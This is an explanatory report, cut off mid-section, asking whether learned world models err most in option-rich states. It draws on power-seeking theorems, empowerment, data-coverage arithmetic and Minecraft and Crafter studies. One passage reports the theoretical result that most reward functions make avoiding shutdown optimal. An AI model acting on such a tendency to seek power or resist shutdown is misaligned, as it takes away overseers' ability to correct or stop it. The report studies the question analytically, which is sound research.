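# Whether learned world models are least accurate in states that offer many options

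## What are option-rich states, and how can a world model be wrong about them?

A world model is a learned predictor of what happens next, given the current state of an environment and an action. Engineers build world models into robots and game-playing programs so that a planner can search for the actions with the best predicted outcome before the agent acts. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding working models of the physical world in their minds.

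An option-rich state is one from which an agent can bring about many different futures. A person with money in the bank, for example, has more options than a person in a prison cell. Theorems about power-seeking show that, under certain conditions, the best plans for most goals keep many options open. These theorems assume that the agent knows how its environment works. A learned world model only approximates the environment, and it may be least accurate in option-rich states because its training data may contain few examples of them. If so, the errors could hide or exaggerate an agent's tendency to seek power.

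### A robot with eleven rooms to choose from

A robot starts in the lobby of a building. The left door opens on a corridor that leads to a single room, and the right door opens on a hall that leads to ten rooms. The robot cannot stop in the corridor or the hall, and every room locks behind it, so it stays permanently in the first room it enters. Each place is a state, going through a door is an action, and the rule for which door leads where is the dynamics. Researchers call this kind of setup a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

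A goal is a reward function, which assigns each state a number that the robot collects at every step it spends there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, and one two steps away counts γ² times as much. At γ = 0.9, the planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), is ten steps. Suppose a goal gives 0.7 to the corridor's room, 0.9 to the best room off the hall, and nothing to the corridor or the hall. From the corridor, the robot can collect 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.7 + … = 6.3. From the hall, it can collect 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.9 + … = 8.1, so the optimal policy (the rule for choosing actions that collects the most discounted reward) goes right.

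A real robot has to learn its world model from records of past trips, because it isn't given a floor plan. Each record contains a state, an action and the state that followed. The planner runs candidate action sequences through the model, scores the predicted futures and picks the sequence with the best score. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) writes this as a search for the action sequence that minimises a task cost, which depends on the predicted trajectory, the actions and the goal. The cost doesn't depend on the real environment, so the planner scores wrong predictions the same way as right ones.

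### POWER: how well an agent can do, averaged over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure what a state allows by averaging over many possible goals. Draw a reward function R at random, find how well the optimal policy for R does from state s, and take the average over all the draws. With a correction for scale, this is the state's POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

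E is the average over reward functions, and V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the optimal policy collects from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a state leads to n others, in each of which the agent can stay. The optimal policy moves to the best of the n and stays there. Its discounted future reward is γ/(1 − γ) times the highest of n draws. The factor γ/(1 − γ) cancels in POWER, which therefore equals the expected highest draw. All n draws fall below a value x with probability xⁿ, so that expectation is 1 minus the integral of xⁿ from 0 to 1, or n/(n+1). The corridor, with one room, has a POWER of 1/2.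 A hall with two rooms would have 2/3, and the hall with ten has 10/11, about 0.91.

The discount factor γ doesn't affect POWER in this example, but it usually does. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plain-language companion to the paper, Turner describes an agent that can take candy immediately or wait a turn and then choose between chocolate and a hug. When γ is near 0, only the next step counts, so the agent is choosing between two options and its POWER is 2/3. When γ is near 1, the agent is effectively choosing among three final outcomes, and its POWER is 3/4.

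### What the theorem proves

The main argument starts with any goal for which the left door is strictly better. If we swap the corridor's reward with the hall's, and the reward of the corridor's room with that of one of the ten rooms, the right door becomes strictly better, because the robot can now do on the right what it could previously do on the left, and it has nine further rooms to choose from. Every goal that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the right, so at least as many goals favour the right door as the left.

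Turner and colleagues prove this in general. If, after relabelling the states, the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, then the first action leads to at least as much POWER, and is optimal at least as often, for most goals, given some conditions on which states the agent can reach. "Most" means that, of all the ways to shuffle a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour the option-rich action as favour the other. A further theorem shows that agents that care only about long-run average reward tend to end up in the larger set of possible resting places. The work has drawn attention for its results on shutdown. If shutdown is a single state with no way out, and the agent could otherwise reach several resting places, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being shut down.

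If rewards are uniformly random, a very patient robot in the building goes right for 10/11 of goals, because each of the eleven rooms is equally likely to be the best. When γ is near 0, the split is even, because only the rewards in the corridor and the hall affect its choice.

None of this is true by definition, as a small environment in an appendix to the paper shows. One action there leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the action with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, so a few goals with large gains can raise it, while the theorem is about how many goals favour each action.

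The theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment is finite, the agent observes all of it, and the policy is optimal for the real dynamics, which rules out a mistaken world model. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and Turner and Tadepalli later extended the argument to agents that learn from experience. In 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling it correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because he thought it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. His objection concerns where an agent's goals come from. It doesn't affect the result about which plans are best for which goals, which is the part used here.

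John Wentworth's review, published with the same post, raises a difficulty that bears more directly on world models. An MDP treats the whole world as one undivided state, so the theorem cannot be used to identify which features of the world make a state option-rich. Wentworth suggests that a few nearby variables control most of what happens far away, as stocks of resources do in a strategy game. If he is right, a model's accuracy about those variables would matter far more than its average accuracy.

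### Empowerment, and the limits of ranking

Another measure, empowerment, does not depend on the agent's goals. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. This is the largest number of bits that the readings could carry about which actions the agent took, over every way of choosing the actions. In a deterministic world, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

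| Rooms within one step | POWER, uniform rewards | Empowerment, one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| 10 | 10/11 (0.91) | 3.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000/1,001 (0.999) | 10.0 bits |

Both columns rise with the number of rooms, but POWER levels off while empowerment keeps growing. A robot with ten random rooms to choose from can usually find a good one, so 990 more add little POWER. Empowerment also depends on the agent's senses, so a robot that could not tell the ten rooms apart would have zero empowerment in the hall. It depends on the chosen number of steps too. From the lobby, empowerment is 1 bit over one step and 3.5 bits over two. Turner and colleagues criticize the measure for this, and show an environment where its value never converges as the number of steps grows, because it depends on whether that number is odd or even.

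An agent has to use its world model to compute its own empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out that the quality of the model can skew the result, so the agent has only an estimate. The same is true of POWER, or any other count of options a planner might make.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) compares positions without assigning them numbers. In its simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other allows, and others too. Agents with random goals are then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. This strict definition does not rank the hall above the corridor, because the corridor's room is not among the hall's ten. A looser definition, which permits relabelling, does. Tarsney also proves that no notion of power that predicts choices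 in this way can rank every pair of positions. POWER always returns a number, but only relative to a chosen distribution of goals. The term "option-rich" is therefore clear in lopsided comparisons, such as a hall against a corridor or survival against destruction, but disputable in many others.

### Options depend on how the agent represents the world

How many futures a state offers depends on what counts as a different future, and this has led to an objection. Suppose an agent records each of its actions in a blog no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Every history of actions then produces its own state, so the graph of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches everywhere, and all states have equal POWER. In the robot's building, a log of every button the robot presses, even behind a locked door, would give the corridor with its one room as many futures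 as the hall with its ten.

Turner quotes this objection in *MDPs are not subjective* and replies that the modeller has no such freedom. The agent's design fixes how it encodes observations and actions, the environment fixes what each action leads to, and the two together determine the MDP. For example, an agent that receives the ordinary Pac-Man screen does not encode "game over" as 5 googolplex different end states. If it did, most goals would favour dying at once.

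The reply works once someone has chosen an encoding. But it does not show that any one encoding is right, and a different choice can change which states are option-rich. So a weaker form of the objection still holds, namely that option-richness is a property of an agent and an environment together.

This matters more when the encoding is learned. Many world models compress each camera image into a list of numbers and make their predictions in that compressed form. If the compression gives all ten rooms the same numbers, then for the planner the hall has one future and a POWER of 1/2. Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a video world model on 200 simulated control tasks. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, they give the example of an unfamiliar maze. The model may reconstruct the agent and the goal in their correct positions but surround them with the walls of a maze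 from its training data, which changes the options before the model has predicted anything.

### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is a wrong next state, such as predicting the fourth room when the robot takes the third door. Hansen and Wang describe a version of this error that is especially relevant to option-rich states, where the predicted future sometimes hardly depends on the action. To detect this, they shuffle the actions among examples and check whether the model's prediction error changes. In the hall, a model with this fault would predict much the same room whichever of the ten doors the robot took, though each prediction might look realistic.

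Errors also accumulate over steps, because most models take their own last prediction as the input for the next. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) states the standard bound. If the model is off by at most ε per step, and it can widen the gap between two nearby states by at most a factor L per step, then the error after K steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹). With ε = 0.01 and K = 20, the bound is 0.09 for L = 0.9, 0.20 for L = 1 and 1.87 for L = 1.2. In the worst case, two models with equal one-step accuracy can therefore differ about twentyfold in error over a long plan.

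A world model can have low average one-step error and still plan poorly over many steps. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three saved versions of a world model, with a sevenfold range in one-step error, on a task called TwoRoom. With distant goals and a budget of 50 steps, the version with the lowest one-step error succeeded in 12% of episodes, while the others succeeded in 54% and 20%. The comparison covers only one task and three versions of one model, so it doesn't show that accuracy generally hurts planning. Poor planning over many steps matters for option-rich states because their value usually lies several steps ahead.

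An imagined option is a future that the model predicts but the agent cannot reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes states that do not exist in the environment from states that exist but that the agent cannot reach from its current state. In the robot's building, an eleventh door in the hall is an example of the first kind, and a way back out of a locked room is an example of the second. In the paper's test game, an agent must find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can never put either down. Once it has the sword, it cannot reach any state without the sword, but a planner may still pick one as its next target and commit to a plan that cannot work.

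It can be hard to tell why a model treats an unavailable option as available. Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. The street map they reconstructed from a model's generated routes contained streets with impossible orientations, some of which would have needed flyovers, and they concluded that the world model was incoherent. However, when Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the inside of one of these networks in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), they found that its internal representation gave exactly the right set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. Most of the illegal turns arose because the network tracked its location incorrectly and so favoured turns that were legal somewhere else.

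They also found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, which makes most such errors harmless. A model can be wrong about which state it is in and still be right about what the agent can do there. This complicates the report's question, because a model that makes many errors about states may make few about options.

A missing option is a future that the agent could reach but the model leaves out. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) formalises a decision-maker who does not know all the available actions and can discover more only by exploring. Turner and colleagues show in an appendix how missing options can distort estimates of POWER. Their example has an astronomically large number of actions. One state leads to two end states, each reached by half of the actions. Another leads to three, but two of those can each be reached by only one action. With uniformly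 distributed rewards, the true POWER is 2/3 for the first state and 3/4 for the second. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare end states, so it will estimate the second state's POWER as 1/2 and rank it below the first, even though it has more options.

Missing one option lowers a model's estimate of POWER less when more options remain. By the n/(n+1) rule, losing one of two rooms lowers POWER from 2/3 to 1/2, while losing one of ten lowers it from 10/11 to 9/10. The model would have to miss nine of the hall's ten rooms before its estimate of the hall's POWER fell to the corridor's. For a robot with one particular goal, however, a single missing room may be the only one that matters.

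### Three questions

The claim about option-rich states and model error conflates three questions. Are these states rare in world models' training data? Are the models inaccurate in these states, whether because the states are rare or because there is more in them to get wrong? Do the errors lead a planner toward these states or away from them?

The answers can differ. The hall might be rare in the data but still easy to predict, if its doors work like every other door in the building. The model might also get the hall badly wrong without changing the planner's choice. Which way an error pushes the planner depends on the kind of error as well as its size. An imagined room gives the planner one more reason to go right, while a missing room takes one away. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the more an agent plans inside a flawed model, the more it may exploit the model's errors,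 choosing plans that do well only in prediction. This can happen with an imagined room but not with a missing one, because the planner can't choose a room that its model leaves out.

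## Are option-rich states rare in training data?

Some option-rich states are among the most common in the data, and others almost never appear. How often one appears depends on the layout of the environment and on who gathers the data. Three small invented environments show the effect of layout. In each, an agent picks every action at random, so arithmetic gives the frequencies.

### A hub with ten rooms

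Suppose the ten rooms off the hall in the robot's building no longer lock, so each one leads back to the hall. Over a long record, a robot that wanders at random spends half its steps in the hall and a twentieth in each room, because it leaves the hall through each of the ten doors equally often.

These figures follow from a general rule about random walks. Suppose every connection works in both directions and the walker chooses evenly among the connections of its current state. In the long run, it spends d/(2E) of its time in a state, where d is the number of connections that state has and E is the total number in the environment. For the hub, d and E are both 10, which gives 1/2. The walker uses each of a state's d exits on 1/d of its visits to that state, so every exit in the environment accounts for the same share of all moves, 1/(2E).

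An agent that acts at random therefore visits junctions more often, but the two-way doors also shrink the hub's advantage over the rooms. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. The best plan here alternates between the hub and the best room. With uniform rewards, the hub's POWER is (10/11 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) and a room's is (1/2 + 10γ/11)/(1 + γ). When γ is near 0 these are 0.91 and 0.50, but at γ = 0.9 they are 0.72 and 0.69, because an agent in a room is only one step from the hub. So the hub is common in the data, but it is much richer in options than the rooms only if the agent looks no more than a step or two ahead.

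### A lock with twenty steps

The hall could also be behind a lock. To open it, the robot has to press the right one of two buttons twenty times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Random pressing succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts. The average attempt lasts about two presses, so the robot needs about 2.1 million presses for each arrival. A record of a million attempts has a 39% chance of containing no arrivals. Each time the robot gets through, it enters only one of the ten rooms, so it enters any given room about once in ten million attempts.

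The hall offers far more than the start of the lock because, at γ = 0.9, a reward twenty steps away counts for only 12% of its value. An agent at the start can still reach the same rooms in principle.

Real tasks can be harder than this. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and crafting tools, using the same mouse and keyboard controls as people. A player already facing a tree needs 60 consecutive attack actions to get one log, and the paper estimates a random player's chance of doing this at 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸.

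The difficulty of collecting wood comes more from the controls than from the tree. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which one action interacts with whatever is in front of the player. An agent acting at random collected wood in 24.4% of episodes. A state's rarity can therefore depend on how the designers divide behaviour into actions.

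### A tree of irreversible choices

In the last environment, the agent chooses among three branches at each of five levels and can never go back. There are 3⁵ = 243 endpoints. The agent can reach all of them from the root, 81 after one choice, and then 27, 9, 3 and 1 after each further choice.

In this tree, the option-rich states are the best covered, because the number of visits to a state is proportional to the number of ends still open from it. Every episode passes through the root, one in three passes through a given state on the first level, and one in 243 reaches a given end. A set of 10,000 episodes therefore contains 10,000 records of the root, about 123 of a given fork on the last level, and about 41 of a given end. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, POWER also falls, from 243/244 at the root to 3/4 at the last fork and 1/2 at an end.

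A collection of chess games has roughly this shape, since every game contains the starting position and very few contain any particular endgame. In the tree, the agent starts with all its options and loses them, while in the lock it has to get past an obstacle to gain them.

### Ten exits share the records of one

Coverage is how densely the training data samples states and actions, so it depends on more than the number of visits to a state. Each visit provides direct data only about the exit the agent took. Dilution occurs when the same number of visits is spread over more exits. If two states are visited equally often, and one has ten exits while the other has one, each of the ten gets on average a tenth as many records as the single exit.

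Suppose every door jams on 20% of tries, and the model estimates this rate separately for each door. After 1,000 visits to a corridor with one exit, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. After 1,000 visits to a hall with ten exits, each door has about 100 records and the standard error is 4.0 points. This is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as the corridor's, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

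In the hub environment, the hub gets ten times as many visits as any room, which cancels the dilution: each of its ten exits has exactly as many records as a room's only exit. In the tree, the root's extra visits more than make up for being split among three exits. Each exit of the root appears in a third of episodes, while each exit of a last-level fork appears in one in 243. States behind the lock already get few visits, and dilution leaves even fewer records for each option there.

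The factor of √10 assumes that the model learns about each door separately. A model that has learned that all doors jam equally often can pool the 1,000 records, so the hall's extra doors don't make its estimates less accurate. If each door always leads to the same place, the model needs only one record of a door to learn where it goes, and errors come only from doors the agent never tried. After 20 visits to the hall, each of the ten doors has a 12% chance of being untried, so the model will miss 1.2 rooms on average. With two doors, the chance for each is about one in a million.

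People and trained agents don't use exits evenly, which makes dilution worse. A state can be common in the data while most of its options are rare. If the robot's operator uses one door on 90% of visits, then 1,000 visits give 900 records of that door and about 11 of each of the others. The standard error for each neglected door is about 12 percentage points, nine times that of the favourite. Human play in Minecraft is also uneven. Baker and colleagues found that the most common action, pressing nothing and leaving the mouse still, made up 35% of all actions.

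### Bottlenecks

Agents that pursue goals produce different data from agents that wander, and the difference is large at bottlenecks, states that many routes must pass through. Turner and colleagues mention a 2002 paper in which Menache and colleagues identified bottleneck states useful for many goals and had an agent navigate toward them. If such states are both useful and hard to avoid, a world model's training data should include many of them.

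A small floor plan shows when this is true. Two square rooms of 25 tiles each are joined by a single doorway tile. An agent can reach 39 of the 51 tiles within five steps from the doorway, compared with 30 from the centre of either room. The doorway therefore has more options than the centre over five steps, but fewer over one step, because it touches two tiles and the centre touches four. How often a random walk visits a tile depends only on the tile's number of immediate connections. By the d/2E rule, the walk spends 1.2% of its steps in the doorway, half as many as on a tile in the middle of a room.

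If the agent instead repeatedly picks a random tile in the rooms as its goal and walks there by a shortest route, about 51% of its journeys cross from one room to the other, always through the doorway. A journey takes 5.9 steps on average, so the doorway accounts for 8.6% of steps, seven times its share under random walking. The argument that junctions are well covered is therefore much stronger when the data comes from agents with varied goals. If all the goals were in one room, the doorway would rarely appear in the data.

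A skilled collector also gets through the lock more often. A robot that presses the right button 90% of the time gets through on 12% of attempts, and one that is right 99% of the time gets through on 82%. But a perfect expert's records contain no wrong presses, so a model trained on them has no evidence that a mistake sends the robot back to the start.

### Tools and actions in Crafter

Crafter provides actual frequencies for an environment where possessions unlock actions. Ten of the player's 17 actions have no effect without the right materials, and making tools also requires the right equipment nearby. An empty-handed player can use at most the other seven (waiting, moving in four directions, interacting and sleeping). A player who carries wood, stone, coal, iron and a sapling and stands near a table and a furnace can use all 17, which raises the upper limit on one-step empowerment from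 2.8 bits to 4.1. Tools also extend what the interact action can do, since the player can't collect stone without a wood pickaxe.

Hafner reports the share of episodes in which players reached each of 22 achievements at least once. The agents' figures cover every episode in one million training steps. The agent Plan2Explore uses a world model to seek out experiences predicted to be informative, and DreamerV2 learns a world model and also receives rewards for achievements. The human figures come from 100 games by five people who knew the rules and had practised for several hours.

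| Achievement | Random actions | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 46.8% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Place table | 4.4% | 16.3% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 3.3% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.5% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Place furnace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 32% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26% |
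| Collect diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12% |

In Crafter, all six tools require a table, which appears in about one in 23 episodes of random play and in every human game. Making an iron pickaxe requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron, so a player who can make one can also take most of the 17 actions. Human experts reached that point in at least 26% of games, while the rates for random and curious agents round to zero. Option-rich states are therefore clearly rare in data from these agents, but the case for their rarity is much weaker in human data.

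Still, rare states don't always offer many options. The diamond is the rarest item in the table, but no action requires one, so collecting it opens up nothing further. An iron pickaxe opens up only the diamond, while placing a crafting table makes at least ten other achievements possible. The early states, which are common, are richer if we count everything that lies ahead, as in the tree, but the late states are richer if we count what the player can do within a few steps, as in the lock, because a player with every tool can do everything a beginner can and more. Hafner did not measure POWER or empowerment, so we can't tell from the data which description fits Crafter better.

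Experts also don't cover everything better than novices. Human experts planted a sapling in 24% of games, compared with 44.6% of episodes for random play and 94.2% for Rainbow, another agent trained on rewards. Experts had less use for planting, so their data contains less of it.

Recording play by a sufficiently skilled agent can remove much of the scarcity. *CrafterDojo* (2025) presents a trained policy with higher success rates than human experts on all 22 achievements, and proposes using it to record play in bulk. The iron tools would no longer be rare in such a dataset.

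### What the Minecraft recordings contain

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the world model in Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent, on 2,541 hours of Minecraft play that Baker and colleagues had paid contractors to record. Hafner and colleagues don't report how often each item appears in the recordings, but Baker and colleagues give some figures about the contractors.

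Proficient contractors crafted an average of 5.44 crafting tables per hour of play, or about one every 13,000 frames at 20 frames per second. If that rate held throughout the 2,541 hours, the recordings would show about 14,000 tables being crafted, which is a large number of examples even though they take up a small fraction of the frames.

Players spend much more time owning tools than making them. Proficient players take a median of 2.3 minutes to make stone tools. At one stage the contractors had to start a new world every 30 minutes, so a typical player would have had stone tools for over 90% of a session, barring losses. Crafting a tool takes only a moment. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022), a report on a contest to build diamond-finding agents, uses the wooden pickaxe to illustrate the "rarity of important events". To make one, the player has to craft a table, place it, face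 it and then take one particular action. The training data may therefore contain thousands of frames in which the player has a pickaxe for every frame that shows how to get one.

More advanced items are less frequent. When contractors were asked to make a diamond pickaxe, they obtained an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, a diamond in 15% and the diamond pickaxe in 12%. Much of the other data came from different instructions. Two of these tasks, gathering as much wood as possible and building a basic house in ten minutes (about 420 hours of recordings), limited players to wooden or stone tools. But the recordings also include long stretches of free play, which may contain more advanced items, so the 57% could be too high or too low for the data as a whole.

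Baker and colleagues' larger collection, about 70,000 hours of online video, leans toward the start of the game because they searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and "let's play minecraft episode 1". For one experiment, they made a subset of about 3,000 hours from the first five minutes of videos whose descriptions suggested the player was starting a new game. People who assemble data often want beginnings because a weak agent needs to learn them first.

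Baker and colleagues nevertheless judged that contractors "reach most relevant parts of the state space". *MineRL* (2019), which describes an earlier set of human recordings, reports near-complete coverage of Minecraft, with survival-mode play spread over 24 million square metres of terrain. But *SEIHAI* (2021), an entry in the contest that used those recordings, notes that most of them come from small tasks such as navigation and chopping trees. Both can be true, because a dataset can cover nearly all of the game even if most of it shows only a few activities.

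Differences in episode length also unbalance the data. Hansen and Wang used 260 episodes for each of their 200 training tasks, but the episodes lasted from 25 to 1,000 steps. As a result, the 20 largest tasks had 26% of all frames and the 20 smallest had 0.7%. This imbalance matters because they also found that errors concentrate where coverage is low.

Engineers can correct for rarity by training a model on rare events more often. *GameWAM* (2026) selects training clips from the contractor recordings around particular game events, so that the most frequent events don't dominate. Hafner and colleagues did something similar for the part of Dreamer 4 that chooses actions, drawing half of its training sequences from stretches of play that accomplish a task. They trained the world model's predictions only on the other half, which was sampled evenly, "to avoid optimistic generations", since a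 model trained mostly on successful crafting may predict success too readily. Advanced items therefore appeared in the data for those predictions only as often as in the contractors' recordings.

### Agents that gather their own data

An agent that learns by acting changes its own data as it improves. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer agent that started Minecraft with no human recordings. All of its training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, while none of the comparison agents found one. Its action set included ready-made crafting commands, which considerably shortened the sequence of actions it had to discover. Baker and colleagues' agent used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. It never learned to collect logs reliably when it started from random behaviour, but when it started from imitation of human videos, it learned to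 obtain diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes. In both cases a state that was absent from the early data became fairly common later, but only because the agent had a way to reach it for the first time.

An agent that seeks options would make option-rich states common in its data once it had found them, but it would not necessarily learn much about the options themselves. Suppose the agent in the tree could wait at the root indefinitely and valued keeping all 243 ends open. It would produce thousands of records of the root and none of the branches. A curious agent would also visit the root, but it would then try the branches, because its reward comes from what it has yet to learn. Its data would therefore include where the branches lead.

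## Are world models less accurate where data is rare or options are many?

Several experiments show fairly directly that world models are less accurate where their training data is scarce. It is much less clear whether having many options makes a state harder to predict once the model has seen it as often as other states. None of the experiments measured POWER or empowerment alongside model error, so any conclusion about option-rich states has to be inferred from them.

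### Errors at the edge of the data

Hansen and Wang studied where and why a world model fails. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks and trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of those tasks. The 65,600 episodes include expert play, random actions, expert play with deliberate disturbances, and play by people using a keyboard. Because Hansen and Wang had the simulators, they could compare the model's predictions with what happened.

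They call the model's failures hallucinations because the predicted video still looks plausible, and they describe three kinds. The model can get the scene wrong before it predicts anything, as in the example of the maze with the wrong walls. Its prediction can fail to reflect the agent's action. The model can also predict something physically impossible, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point. This third kind is most frequent in states with little data.

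They developed three warning signals for these failures that can be measured while the model is running. The first turns a predicted frame into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much has changed. The second measures how much the prediction shifts as the model refines it, and the third measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. On about 9,000 held-out video sequences, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error of the predicted video.

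That correlation does not directly link coverage to error, because a model can be uncertain for reasons other than thin data. Another of their tests is more direct. It scores how well different measures identify two of the failures. The score is the probability that a measure ranks a failure above a non-failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Model ignores the action | Predicted scene diverges |
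|---|---|---|
| Change after re-encoding | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Shift during refinement | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Difference between random starts | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to the nearest training data | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Of these measures, distance to the nearest training data is the closest to coverage, and it predicts both failures moderately well. The number of frames predicts them barely better than guessing. This makes sense if tasks differ in how much there is to see. A thousand frames show most of what a swinging pendulum can do, but not most of a dungeon with many rooms. A state with many options may likewise need more data than other states for the same coverage.

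Motion alone predicts diverging scenes about as well as the three warning signals do. Hansen and Wang caution that busy scenes inflate the raw signals, so they divide each signal by the typical amount of motion in the task. States with many options may often be busy, so higher raw error in those states could reflect motion rather than poor modelling. Dividing by a task's average does not correct for differences between busy and quiet moments within the task.

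A training experiment gives better evidence that thin data causes errors. Hansen and Wang continued training on the same data but drew examples evenly across tasks, so that short tasks counted as much as long ones. Predicted video improved by 0.42 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity when they did this only for the part of the model that encodes images, and by 0.88 decibels when they also did it for the part that predicts the next state.

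On four tasks, they also mapped how often the agent or a key object occupied each position. The re-encoding signal was strongest where data was sparse, especially near the edge of the visited area. States near that edge can have few or many options. In the floor plan with two rooms and a doorway, an agent in a far corner can reach 19 tiles within five steps, compared with 30 from the centre of the room, so errors near the walls would affect states with few options. The hall behind the twenty-step lock is also at the edge of the data, but it has more nearby options than any state before it.

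### Familiar states, unfamiliar plans

A world model can be accurate about a state and still be wrong about most of the plans that start there. The clearest evidence comes from older work on MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games by searching a learned model. This model predicts rewards, the value of positions and MuZero's own likely moves, but not images. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023, revised 2024), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 20 to 30 agents on each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout.

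Researchers sampled states that the agents had visited. From each state, they ran every possible action sequence of a fixed length (eight steps in Cart Pole, four in the other two games) through both the learned model and the real game, and compared the total rewards. In all three games, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

The starting states were familiar, so rare starting states can't explain the result. But an unlikely sequence of actions soon leads to unfamiliar states, and trained agents avoid sequences that end badly. So the study doesn't show whether the model was wrong about untried actions themselves or about the unusual and often disastrous situations they lead to.

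He and colleagues then tested how these errors affect planning. MuZero's search normally follows a policy prior, a learned guess about which actions are worth trying. When they removed the prior so that the search treated all actions alike, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the game's true rules. They also found that in Cart Pole the prior steers the search toward plans the model predicts more accurately. They warn that their conclusions may not apply to other kinds of world model.

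In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) later confirmed that MuZero's errors grow in unfamiliar states. They added a component that turns the model's internal states back into boards and images. They then gave fully trained models games from the beginning of training, which were unfamiliar by then, and the errors were generally larger than on recent games. Planning partly made up for the errors, although very large searches made play worse.

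Guei and colleagues also found that errors built up more slowly in Go and Gomoku than in three Atari games. Go was easier to predict than Breakout, even though a player can choose among 81 points on an empty 9×9 Go board and can do little more in Breakout than move a paddle left or right. The researchers suggest that board games are easier to predict because they look simpler, so this isn't a controlled test of how the number of options affects accuracy. Still, it shows that a large number of actions doesn't have to produce large errors when one rule covers them all.

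The MuZero results also suggest that ordinary accuracy tests understate errors in states with many options. When the robot's operator used one of the hall's ten doors on 90% of visits, the typical error in the estimated jamming rate was 1.3 percentage points for that door and 12 for each of the others. A test on similar records would weight the doors by use, giving an average error of 2.4 points. For a planner that considers all ten doors equally, the average error would be 10.9 points, 4.5 times as much. The corridor has only one door, so the two averages would be the same there.

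*Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves a general version of this. For the first candidates a planner samples, the model's error is at most its error on the training actions plus a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the candidates and the data. The result covers one prediction step and no longer applies directly once the planner starts refining its search. The robot planner in *Back on Track* (2026) keeps this mismatch small by sampling candidates around the action the robot's existing policy would take, because implausible actions push the model away from its training data.

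### Large errors don't always spoil plans

If a world model is less accurate in unfamiliar states, we might expect plans to fail where its errors are largest. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *stable-worldmodel* using Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They planned from four increasingly unfamiliar sets of 256 recordings: expert episodes from the training data, new expert episodes, random-action episodes, and random-action episodes with altered colours, shapes and sizes.

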